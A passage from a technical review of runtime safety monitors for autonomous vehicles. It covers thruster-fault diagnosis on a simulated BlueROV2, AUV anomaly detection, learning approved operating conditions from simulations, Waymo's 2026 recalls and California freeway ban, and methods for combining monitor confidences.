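The decision to accept or reject is an example of selective classification, in which a system may decline to answer. Its designers have to balance coverage, the share of answers the system accepts, against risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Stojcsics and colleagues combined credibility and confidence into a weighted sum and calculated coverage and risk at every possible threshold, using eight separate test sequences. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. They chose the weights that gave the lowest average risk along the curve, and an engineer can then pick a point on it that suits the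 mission. The resulting rule accepts a diagnosis if

0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1.

The negative weight on confidence is strange. Suppose the chosen class has a p-value of 0 and a rival class has 0.8. Confidence is then 0.2, the sum is −0.06, and the rule accepts the diagnosis even though another class is far more plausible according to the monitor. If the rival were also implausible, the rule would reject the diagnosis. Such conflicts may have been rare in the eight sequences. Confidence would then have been high nearly all the time, and the rule would mostly have acted as a minimum for credibility. Excluding negative weights would still be safer.

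Stojcsics and colleagues report that recall rose from 84.05% for the network alone to 98.37% with the rule, but these figures appear to measure different things. The 84.05% is the network's accuracy. The published numbers are consistent if the 98.37% is the share of correct diagnoses that the rule accepted. By that definition, the network alone would have a recall of 100%, because it rejects nothing without a rule.

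On this reading, the published recall and rejection rates give the following split of all diagnoses.

| Outcome | Network alone | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong and accepted | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Correct and rejected | 0% | 1.4% |
| Wrong and rejected | 0% | 11.2% |

The rule lowers the error rate among accepted diagnoses from 16% to about 5.5% while rejecting few correct ones. This substantial drop is a better measure of the monitor's value than the rise in recall.

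The same reading reproduces the published accuracy of a simpler rule, which accepted a diagnosis only if the network's own confidence score exceeded 0.99. It does not fit the figures for a rule that used credibility alone. That rule reportedly accepted 91.64% of the correct diagnoses, which would be 77% of all diagnoses, but it reportedly accepted only 70.5% of all diagnoses, correct or not. Either that column contains an error or Stojcsics and colleagues calculated it differently.

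The comparison with the network's own score is also weaker evidence for the Siamese monitor than it seems. At a threshold of 0.99, the score-based rule rejected 81% of all diagnoses. A lower threshold would have rejected fewer, but Stojcsics and colleagues do not show how many errors would have remained. The Siamese monitor may well be better, but a fair test would compare the two rules at the same coverage.

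### From diagnosis to action

To balance a mildly damaged thruster, the software sets its partner to the middle of the diagnosed band, so for a thruster at 63% it sets the partner to 65%. If the band is correct, the mismatch is at most five percentage points.

It switches off both thrusters after severe damage because running a motor with a net around it could make the damage worse. There are also few alternatives, since a single class covers everything from 0% to 50% and so gives no target for the partner thruster.

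A behaviour tree coordinates these responses with the rest of the mission. Behaviour trees come from computer games, where they control characters. The leaves of the tree are actions and conditions, such as "follow the pipe" or "is the battery low?", and the branches determine which leaves run. A sequence branch runs its children in order, a selector runs the highest-priority child that applies, and a parallel branch runs its children together. At each update, every active part reports that it is running, has succeeded or has failed. Engineers can add a new response by inserting a branch, whereas a state machine, the usual alternative, becomes hard to manage as it grows.

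The BlueROV2 software runs three branches in parallel. The first copies sensor readings into shared memory and sets warning flags when the readings cross preset limits. The second contains thruster diagnosis, obstacle avoidance and the list of mission tasks. The third is a selector that either carries out the current task or interrupts it with one of six failsafes. If several failsafes apply, the one highest in this table takes control.

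| Priority | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Battery low | Surface |
| 2 | Sensor failure, such as a thruster speed sensor | Surface |
| 3 | Obstacle too close | Abandon the mission and surface, avoiding obstacles |
| 4 | Only enough charge left to return home | Return home |
| 5 | Maximum distance from home reached | Return home |
| 6 | Pipe lost for too long | Loiter until it reappears |

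A fixed order makes the vehicle's behaviour easy to predict and prevents two failsafes from giving conflicting commands. However, a horizontal thruster fault is not on the list, so the vehicle adjusts its thrust and continues the mission. After a severe fault it will move much more slowly and may need more energy to get home. Stojcsics and colleagues do not describe adjusting the return-home calculation for this.

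The weakest part of the design is that the software records the vehicle as normal whenever the rule rejects a diagnosis. A rejection means only that the monitor classed the diagnosis as unreliable, and the vehicle may be badly damaged. For the reasons given above, two thrusters failing together would probably match none of the 22 classes. The weighted sum would then be close to −0.3, the rule would reject the diagnosis, and the vehicle would continue as if nothing had failed. The design therefore tends to respond least to faults that were poorly covered in its training.

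A separate "unknown" state would avoid this. In that state, the vehicle could slow down, keep any thrust adjustment already in place, and surface if the uncertainty lasted. About one diagnosis in eight was rejected in the tests, so the vehicle should respond drastically only after several rejections in a row.

With one diagnosis a second, a 4.8% error rate among accepted diagnoses also means a wrong one about every 21 seconds on average. Many of these errors may only be mix-ups between neighbouring bands, which do little harm, but Stojcsics and colleagues do not break the errors down or give a separate false-alarm rate for a healthy vehicle.

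### Results of the simulated missions

Stojcsics and colleagues tested the whole system on missions with five waypoints and a time limit of 150 seconds. They ran 60 missions with faults, three for each of the 20 classes of horizontal thruster damage, both with and without diagnosis and reallocation.

In one mission, the front left thruster dropped to 41% efficiency during a turn. Without thrust reallocation, the vehicle had too little turning force for its last right turn. With reallocation, the network detected the fault after one second, the software switched off both front thrusters, and the vehicle reached the last waypoint. In another mission, a rear right thruster dropped to 66.5%. The software reduced the paired thruster to 65% within three seconds, and the vehicle completed a mission it could not finish without reallocation.

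| Condition | Missions unfinished | Mean time of finished missions | Mean distance from planned track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy vehicle | not reported | 88.67 s | 1.69 m |
| Fault, no reallocation | 27 of 60 | 90.55 s | 5.75 m |
| Fault, with reallocation | 6 of 60 | 88.21 s | 1.63 m |

The fall from 27 unfinished missions to 6 is the most important result. The detailed tables in the original clearly show that the 6 failures occurred with diagnosis, although one sentence attributes them to runs without it. The summary table also seems to have swapped the rows for the healthy vehicle and the vehicle with reallocation. The values above follow the original's text, and averaging the results for the individual faults confirms them.

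The mean times understate the benefit of reallocation, showing a gain of only about two seconds, because they leave out the missions that the vehicle never finished. The distances overstate it, because the 5.75 metres without reallocation include the failed missions, while the 1.63 metres with reallocation leave out the two types of fault that still caused failures. Including those faults raises the second figure to about 2 metres. Reallocation therefore reduced the distance by a factor of about 2.9, compared with the 3.5 that Stojcsics and colleagues report.

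All six remaining failures involved severe damage to a rear thruster. The simulated vehicle depends more on its rear thrusters for steering, and switching off both apparently left it unable to complete the course in time. Running both at 41% might have worked, at some risk of further damage, but the software would need a more precise estimate than "below 50%" to try this.

Reallocation took 2.42 seconds on average and 8.37 seconds for the slowest type of fault, a rear thruster at 86.5%. That delay matters little because the vehicle completed its missions with this fault even without reallocation. Vanderbilt University (2023) released the software with the BlueROV2 example, so other groups can repeat the simulations. Stojcsics and colleagues left the move to a real vehicle for later research.

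### Detecting faults that nobody listed

These methods all check for a thruster that has lost power, but vehicles also fail in ways that their designers did not list. One example is Tethys, a 2.3-metre AUV that the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute built for missions lasting weeks. Tethys tilts up or down by moving its heavy battery pack along a screw. In September 2013, the screw broke and the pack slid forward. On its next dive, Tethys descended at more than 30 degrees and hit the seabed within about three minutes. Its rule-based software took another 50 minutes to detect the failure. By then, inflating the buoyancy system and dropping the emergency weight did not bring it up. Tethys spent 27 hours under water before it washed up on a beach 8 kilometres away.

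In response, *A Real-time Vertical Plane Flight Anomaly Detection System* (Raanan, Bellingham and colleagues, 2015) introduced a test that compares how the vehicle is being steered with how it moves. These AUVs normally zigzag between the surface and a set depth. The test raises an alarm if the tail fins are steering strongly upwards while the vehicle is still sinking faster than 0.1 metres per second or pointing down by more than 30 degrees. A similar test detects a vehicle that rises while being steered down. The condition must persist for three consecutive five-second periods, which filters out brief disturbances. On the 2013 recording, the test detected the problem about one minute into the fatal dive.

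This is a simple form of model-based diagnosis that uses a few thresholds from earlier voyages instead of an equation of motion. It detects that the vehicle is not responding, whatever the cause, but does not isolate the broken part.

Raanan and colleagues then ran the test on board another AUV, Daphne, in early 2015. It raised an alarm when the vehicle dived at more than 40 degrees after releasing its emergency weight, because the buoyancy system could not adjust fast enough. The vehicle was in no danger, but the engineers decided to increase the pumping rate. A month later they noticed that the average angle of the tail fins, which should stay constant during a mission, had risen from 2.9 to 4.5 degrees in a day. They inspected Daphne before any accident occurred and found wear in the screw and gearbox that move the battery, the same mechanism that had failed on Tethys.

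*Detection of Unanticipated Faults for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Using Online Topic Models* (Raanan, Bellingham and colleagues, 2018) describes a learned alternative. Topic models were designed to find subjects in collections of text by grouping words that tend to occur together. Here, the "words" are sensor readings, each rounded to one of a fixed set of values. The algorithm groups readings that occur together, without being given the number of groups in advance. Operators then label the groups, for example as "descending" or "stuck on the seabed", and the software assigns each new observation to the most similar group.

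The model learned from the 2013 mission, including the accident. The researchers then tested it on recordings from two later missions:

- In 2015, a software error disabled the battery mechanism and the vehicle again hit the seabed. The model detected the fault 3.8 minutes before impact, though 1.65 minutes after the vehicle's own software had reported the overloaded mechanism. It classified the vehicle's health correctly in 99.5% of observations.
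- In 2016, nothing went wrong. The model raised no false alarm in 146,305 observations, even though the vehicle used a diving mode that was absent from the training data.

The model raised no false alarms on real recordings, which is impressive. The detection result is much weaker evidence, because thousands of observations came from a single fault, which affected the same mechanism as the fault in the training data. The test therefore shows that the model can recognise a similar fault, which is less than the word "unanticipated" in the title suggests. For new faults, the researchers propose measuring how poorly the model explains an observation. This measure peaked at the 2013 failure, but it also rose during ordinary turns between descent and ascent.

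On the 2013 recording, the model raised the alarm only 25 seconds before impact. Raanan and colleagues argue that the vehicle could still have avoided the seabed by stopping its thruster and inflating its buoyancy system, which seems optimistic with so little time. The simpler test from 2015 would have given roughly a minute more warning, so the learned method was not clearly better here. Kemp and Raanan took a narrower approach and monitored the battery mechanism directly. They found that a small number of features was enough to detect both known and new faults in it, with few false alarms.

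### Diagnosis and recovery on real vehicles

Several groups have since trained classifiers on data from real underwater vehicles. A common benchmark is a dataset from an AUV called Haizhe, which includes slight and severe propeller damage. A classifier trained on a fixed list of faults has no class for a new one, and retraining it only on the new fault tends to make it worse at recognising the old ones. This problem also affects the 22 classes of Stojcsics and colleagues. *A New Incremental Learning Method Based on Rainbow Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses it using the Haizhe data. The method stores a fixed number of old samples for each fault, from typical to borderline cases, and mixes them with the new data. Someone still has to recognise and label the new fault first, so the method helps more on later missions than on the current one.

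Reported accuracies are often high. Li and colleagues cite one network that reached 91.4% with some sensor data missing, and another that reached 98.4% with few training samples. *Propeller Fault Classification for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* reports that a network combining electrical current with underwater sound scored 99.94% in a pool and 99.06% in a lake. The small drop in the lake is encouraging, but at one diagnosis a second, a 1% error rate would still produce about 36 wrong diagnoses an hour.

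*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) notes that most classical methods check for faults that engineers have defined in advance, and explores using language models to diagnose other faults.

Other recent experiments test the response to a fault but not its diagnosis. *Constraint-Unified MPC for Over-Actuated Surface Vehicles with Post-Detection Fault Reconfiguration* (2026) describes trials on Lake Zürich in which a surface vessel followed a 10-metre square with one or two thrusters disabled. In the runs where the fault was present from the start, the controller received an external signal about it before the vessel moved. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the lower rudder of a small underwater vehicle before launch, and a dedicated sensor reported whether the rudder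 was healthy.

The number of failed thrusters also limits what any controller can do. In *AquaChat++* (2025), a BlueROV2 with one disabled thruster followed its path with minor deviations after the software redistributed the thrust. With three disabled, its heading error grew from about 0.15 radians to more than 1 radian, or nearly 60 degrees.

A controller may be able to cope with mild damage without explicit diagnosis. *AquaWAM* (2026) presents a learned controller that adjusts to unexplained disturbances. With one thruster at half power, it completed 21 of 40 trials, compared with 4 of 40 for an earlier controller. When that thruster had no power, a fault absent from the controller's training data, it completed only 4. These results fit the division between mild and severe damage in the BlueROV2 software and suggest that diagnosis is most valuable when a thruster fails completely and the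 vehicle must change how it moves. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos plan to connect their diagnosis to a controller that can make such changes.

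## Recognising that the vehicle has left its approved operating conditions

A vehicle can be working perfectly and still be in a place or in weather it isn't approved for. Its operational design domain lists the approved conditions, usually in a document written for engineers and regulators. Before a runtime monitor can use these limits, engineers have to turn each one into a condition that software can check during operation.

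Geographic limits are the easiest to turn into runtime checks. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the area in which Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, may operate, and Waymo shades that area on a map. The software only has to compare the car's position with the boundary.

| Condition | How the vehicle can check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Road: position | Satellite positioning and a stored map | The map may be out of date |
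| Road: rain | Rain sensor or weather service | Rain varies from street to street |
| Road: visibility | Distance at which sensors still detect known objects | There may be no known object nearby |
| Road: flooding, closed lanes | Learned model using camera and laser data | The model may be wrong |
| AUV: depth | Pressure sensor | Few |
| AUV: current | Velocity over the seabed minus velocity through the water | The seabed must be within sonar range |
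| AUV: seabed type | Learned model using sonar images | The model may be wrong |
| AUV: navigation error | Estimate based on sensor quality and distance travelled | The vehicle cannot confirm it without an outside position fix |

A monitor needs a margin even when it measures an operating condition directly. Suppose an AUV is approved to a depth of 100 metres, its depth reading can be wrong by 1 metre, and it needs 10 seconds to stop a descent of 0.5 metres per second. The monitor has to raise the alarm at a reading of 94 metres, because the vehicle may already be 1 metre deeper than the reading and may sink another 5 metres before it stops.

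Navigation error makes map limits less reliable under water. GPS signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so the vehicle estimates its position by adding its measured movements to its last known position, and the measurement errors accumulate. If the error grows by 1% of the distance travelled, it reaches 80 metres after 8 kilometres. A vehicle whose estimated position is 60 metres inside the boundary could already be outside it. The monitor should therefore shrink the permitted area as the dive continues, until the vehicle gets a new position fix.

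No sensor directly measures seabed type or whether a lane is closed, so a learned model has to infer these conditions, and that model needs its own check for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can sometimes use a measured quantity instead. For example, heavy rain on a low-lying road is a cruder sign of flooding than an image of the water, but a rain gauge can measure it without a neural network.

### Learning the limits from simulated runs

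Engineers often know what a vehicle has to achieve but not the conditions in which it will succeed. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes how to learn those conditions from simulations with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit. Its example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is left or right of the runway centreline, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. The researchers had no information about the images used to train TaxiNet, so they could not infer its limits from the training data.

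A short program first defines the range of situations to simulate. For TaxiNet, the time of day varies from 6 am to 6 pm, and it rains in a third of the runs. The aircraft starts up to 8 metres from the centreline, pointing up to 30 degrees to either side. VerifAI picks situations from these ranges, runs each in a flight simulator, and checks whether the aircraft meets a requirement, such as not being more than 2.5 metres off the centreline for more than 10 time steps. VerifAI can also measure how close each run came to breaking the requirement, and use this to search for situations in which the aircraft is more likely to fail.

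The recorded runs then have to become training data for the monitor:

- Engineers remove everything that the aircraft could not reliably observe in operation. The simulator has perfect information about the aircraft's position, for example, but the monitor will not.
- The software cuts each run into short overlapping segments, so that the monitor does not depend on how a run began. A small patch of skid marks may disturb TaxiNet only briefly, while a long stretch could take the aircraft off the runway, so a segment has to be long enough to distinguish them.
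- Each segment gets a label according to what happens after it. If the aircraft breaks the requirement within a set number of steps, the label is "unsafe". This period, called the prediction horizon, should be at least as long as the vehicle needs to carry out its safe response.

A run of 100 steps, with segments of 10 steps and a horizon of 5 steps, gives 86 labelled segments. Some may contradict each other. Two segments can show the same weather and time of day, yet only one leads to a failure because of something the monitor cannot observe. Labelling both as unsafe reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

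Torfah and colleagues suggest that a TaxiNet monitor could use the weather and the time of day, and that it may be better to leave out the camera images and the network's own output. This keeps the monitor independent of the component it checks. Leaving out images is not always possible, though, since detecting skid marks would presumably require a camera or a very recent survey of the runway.

The last step is to train the monitor, and some learning methods come with a statistical guarantee. In a standard textbook result, an algorithm chooses from N candidate monitors one that makes no mistakes on n independent simulated cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases is then at most ε, provided that

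n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and a δ of 0.001, about 2,070 cases are enough. The 86 overlapping segments from one run are not independent, so a cautious engineer would count runs, not segments.

The guarantee also applies only to new cases drawn from the same simulator in the same proportions. The TaxiNet program includes no night scenes, so a monitor trained on it can't be relied on at night, and engineers would have to add an explicit limit on the time of day. An AUV developer could use the same method by varying the current, the height above the seabed and how much of the pipe is buried, then labelling segments by whether the vehicle later loses the pipe. The result would depend heavily on how realistic the simulated sonar was.

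### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 recalls show how hard it is to enforce approved operating conditions on real roads. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal report of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Manufacturers usually fix software defects with an update, and the cars can often stay in service.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The software had detected a possible hazard, but its response was too weak.

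Waymo narrowed its approved operating conditions the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. A car kept away from these roads does not have to recognise floodwater on them, but this works only if somebody predicts where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

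Closed freeway lanes were a more persistent problem. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, using the same software and sensors as in the city, after extra testing in simulation and on closed courses (Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025)). In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

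When Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, it said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo's update addressed both possible causes and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

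Twelve of these 13 entries happened on two days. It is unclear from the filing whether the cars met the same closures, but clusters are to be expected when a fleet runs the same software, because if one car mishandles a closure, the next probably will too. A fleet operator can reduce repeat entries by blocking the road for the rest of the fleet as soon as one car makes the mistake.

### The November recall and California's freeway ban

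The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to press accounts of a further NHTSA filing. On 6 November, Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce its cars' exposure to such closures, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Both Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) give these dates, although Wilkins describes the 6 November change as a software update. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

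At the earlier rate of eight entries in 37 days, we would expect fewer than one in three days. Three entries are still too few to show that the new limits made matters worse, especially as all three happened on one day, but they do show that the limits were not enough. Limits based on maps and schedules can only exclude closures that the company knows about in advance. The car has to recognise other closures itself from their cones and signs.

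California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". It cited two incidents, which The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates to 5 and 6 November. In one, three cars entered a construction zone. In the other, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports the DMV's observation that the construction-zone incident happened despite restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents in May. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

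Waymo then suspended freeway service nationwide. It had offered this service in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November it filed the closed-lane recall, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In late November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and had not resumed freeway service.

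None of this reveals how Waymo's monitors work. The field for describing the cause is blank in the flood and June filings. The cars failed to recognise a closed lane or to act on what they had detected, but the incidents do not show whether the fault lay in a vision network, the map, the planning software or a separate monitor, or whether a separate monitor exists. The incidents are good evidence that the problem is hard, but they give little basis for judging any particular monitor design.

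### Remembering a stop signal

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, concerning intersections where a person directs traffic. The most detailed account is AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast site's summary of the filing. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline and reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

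If this account is right, the car recognised the signal but did not retain it. The order to stop still applied when the officer was out of sight. Software that recalculates the car's status from each new set of images alone will lose the order as soon as the images stop showing evidence of it. The BlueROV2 software had a similar weakness, because it recorded the vehicle as normal whenever its monitor rejected a diagnosis.

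One way to prevent this is to store the order as a state that ends only on a defined event, such as the officer waving the car on. But if the officer leaves without doing so, the car will wait forever. A time limit would prevent that, but a limit short enough to keep traffic moving may expire while a bus is still blocking the view. When the limit expires, the car could contact a remote operator instead of driving on. An AUV needs the same kind of memory. If it detects a fishing net and then turns its sonar away, the net should stay on its map.

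On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo updated its software that November. NHTSA has since opened a query into whether the update failed to fix the problem, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

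### Where a road vehicle can stop

A car that detects it has left its approved conditions should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop. On a quiet street it can pull over. When Waymo launched freeway rides, CBT News reported that the cars could leave the freeway for a nearby road if necessary. A car already inside a construction zone has no good option. It may block workers and their machines if it stops, or hit them if it carries on. To rejoin the open lanes, it has to merge into fast traffic from between the cones. Slowing down and calling a remote operator, as in the June remedy, is a reasonable compromise, though at freeway speed a car covers a long distance before anyone answers.

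A vehicle's operating limits can rule out its best option. In April 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco could not reroute because its only other path was a freeway, where the company at the time operated only with a human driver. The car pulled over outside the traffic lane, in an area blocked by cones. Other cars, some with human drivers, followed it into the closure, and six Waymos ended up stuck on the ramp. Waymo told The San Francisco Standard that the lanes were clear within 30 minutes (*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024). Pulling over may have been sensible for the first car alone, but it worked badly once other cars in the fleet followed.

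Waiting for a remote operator can also fail when many cars need help at once, because there may be too few operators to answer them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait until they get an answer. Cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*.

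### Comparing the recalls with crash rates

Waymo claims in its own published comparisons that its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. An independent analysis of federal data, in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. This is evidence that the cars are improving, but the analysis compares Waymo with its own past, so it does not test the claim about human drivers.

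The crash figures and the recalls are compatible. BGR reported the figures around the end of 2025, when public freeway service had only just begun, so they mostly cover city driving. A crash rate also leaves out every dangerous situation that ends without a crash, including all 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn.

Those 11 entries are too few to show how dangerous it is to enter a closed lane. If each entry had a 24% chance of causing a collision, and the entries were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries. The true risk may be far lower, but this record is too weak to establish that, and it is weaker still because entries clustered on single days. Regulators therefore have good reason to act on the entries without waiting for a crash. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that self-driving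 vehicles should be held to a higher standard (*California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*).

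## Combining monitors into one estimate of risk

An AUV may carry one monitor for its sonar images, another for its thrusters and a third for its operating conditions. Their outputs are hard to compare, because one may be a martingale, another a credibility figure and a third a distance in metres. The vehicle must still make a single decision, such as whether to keep following the pipe.

The simplest rule is to respond whenever any monitor raises an alarm. But if six independent monitors each give a false alarm in 5% of checks, at least one will give a false alarm in about 26% of checks. Waiting for several alarms at once avoids this, but the vehicle would then not respond to a serious problem that only one monitor can detect. Neither rule accounts for the situation. An unreliable obstacle detector matters little in open water, while a mild thruster fault and a slightly blurred sonar image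 may be dangerous together near a rock. Researchers have therefore developed several ways of combining monitor outputs into one estimate of risk.

### Confidence in the assumptions behind a proof

Engineers can sometimes prove before a mission that a controller will keep a vehicle safe. Their software starts from a set of positions and calculates everywhere the vehicle could go, using models of its motion and sensors. The proof is valid only while its assumptions hold. Confidence composition monitors each assumption and combines the results into an estimated probability that the proof still applies.

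Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, list six assumptions for an AUV that follows a pipe and avoids obstacles:

1. The vehicle's current state is one that the proof covers.
2. The vehicle moves as the model predicts.
3. The measured distance to an obstacle is accurate.
4. The measured distance and direction of the pipe are accurate.
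5. The obstacle detector has not missed an obstacle.
6. The obstacle detector has not reported an obstacle that isn't there.

Requiring all six at all times would make the estimate needlessly low. Assumptions 1, 2 and 4 always matter. When the detector reports no obstacle, the proof also needs assumption 5, and when it reports one, the proof needs 3 and 6. The logical condition for safety is therefore

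(no obstacle reported and 1, 2, 4, 5) or (obstacle reported and 1, 2, 3, 4, 6).

The published formula swaps 5 and 6, which contradicts the explanation beside it. A monitor built from that formula would ignore missed obstacles whenever the detector reported nothing.

Each monitor outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that its assumption holds. These confidences are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that an assumption holds about 80% of the time when its monitor outputs 0.8. Engineers can improve calibration with Platt scaling, which adjusts a monitor's outputs using recorded cases in which they know whether the assumption held.

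Suppose one monitor outputs 90% confidence that the vehicle moves as modelled, and another outputs 80% confidence that the pipe measurements are accurate. In 100 such moments, the first assumption fails in 10 and the second in 20. If the failures are independent, they coincide in 2 of the 100 moments, so both assumptions hold in 72 (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). If the failures never coincide, both hold in only 70 moments, and if they coincide as often as possible, both hold in 80. Without information about dependence, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8.

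The range of possible values for the combined confidence widens as the number of assumptions grows. With ten assumptions at 95% confidence each, the confidence that all ten hold is about 60% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 50% to 95% if they are not.

Dependence matters more when one part serves as a backup for another. Suppose the vehicle has two sonars, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and needs only one of them. If they fail independently, at least one works 98% of the time. If the better sonar fails only when the other has also failed, at least one works 90% of the time, so the chance of losing both rises from 2% to 10%.

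When several assumptions must all hold, a shared cause of failure makes their failures coincide, so the product of their probabilities is too low, which errs on the safe side. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, say instead that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. Shared causes are dangerous for backups, and also when they make several monitors wrong at the same time. Murky water, for example, can make an obstacle detector miss a rock, report one that isn't there and misjudge distances. In their paper on the pipe example, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend monitoring all the assumptions about one component together, using a probability model of how they depend on each other.

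### Results for a simulated underwater vehicle

The 2021 paper tests several ways of combining two monitors' confidences. One multiplies them, and a more cautious version squares the product. Another takes a weighted average, with more weight on the monitor whose output varies less. With equal weights, confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 average to 0.85, but the probability that both assumptions hold cannot exceed 0.8. The paper also tests logistic regression and a Bayesian estimate, which learn from recordings of both monitors running together.

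Ruchkin and colleagues also prove limits on the product's errors, under certain independence conditions. If neither monitor's calibration error ever exceeds 0.05, and both outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the product's average calibration error is at most about 0.14. The limit on overconfidence is much looser, allowing the product to be too high by up to 0.25 even when both monitors are perfectly calibrated. The proofs cover only two monitors, which is a serious restriction for a vehicle with six assumptions.

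In the underwater experiment, a simulated vehicle approached a pipe and had to turn sharply before it came within 10 metres. The vehicle counted as safe if it stayed between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe, the range of its side-looking sonar, for the next 30 seconds. On average, a fin got stuck and limited the turn in a third of the runs. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were among those the proof covered, and the other checked whether its recent motion matched the model. The data came from the first 20 seconds of 194 runs.

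The table shows how well each method predicted safety. Ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The last column gives the largest amount, across ten ranges of confidence, by which the average confidence in a range exceeded the share of moments in that range that were safe.

| Method | Ranking | Average calibration error | Largest overconfidence |
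|---|---|---|---|
| Position monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Squared product | 0.82 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The product ranked moments only slightly better than the position monitor alone, and its average calibration error was almost the same. Its main benefit was less overconfidence. The squared product removed the overconfidence, but it underestimated safety so much that its average calibration error doubled. The Bayesian estimate ranked moments far better than the others. It used data on how the two monitors behave together, and it accumulates evidence over time, which may explain part of its advantage.

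When at least one of the proof's assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so a failed assumption was a good sign of danger. But if a proof covers only a small part of what the vehicle can do safely, its assumptions will often fail without harm, and the monitor will give many false alarms.

In a second experiment, with a simulated car climbing a hill, Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily, but the product's overconfidence hardly changed. One monitor's estimates had become more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%, where an error is most likely to make a vehicle continue into danger. The researchers suggest using the combined figure as an early warning, not as the basis for the final decision about safety.

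### Following a hazard through its barriers

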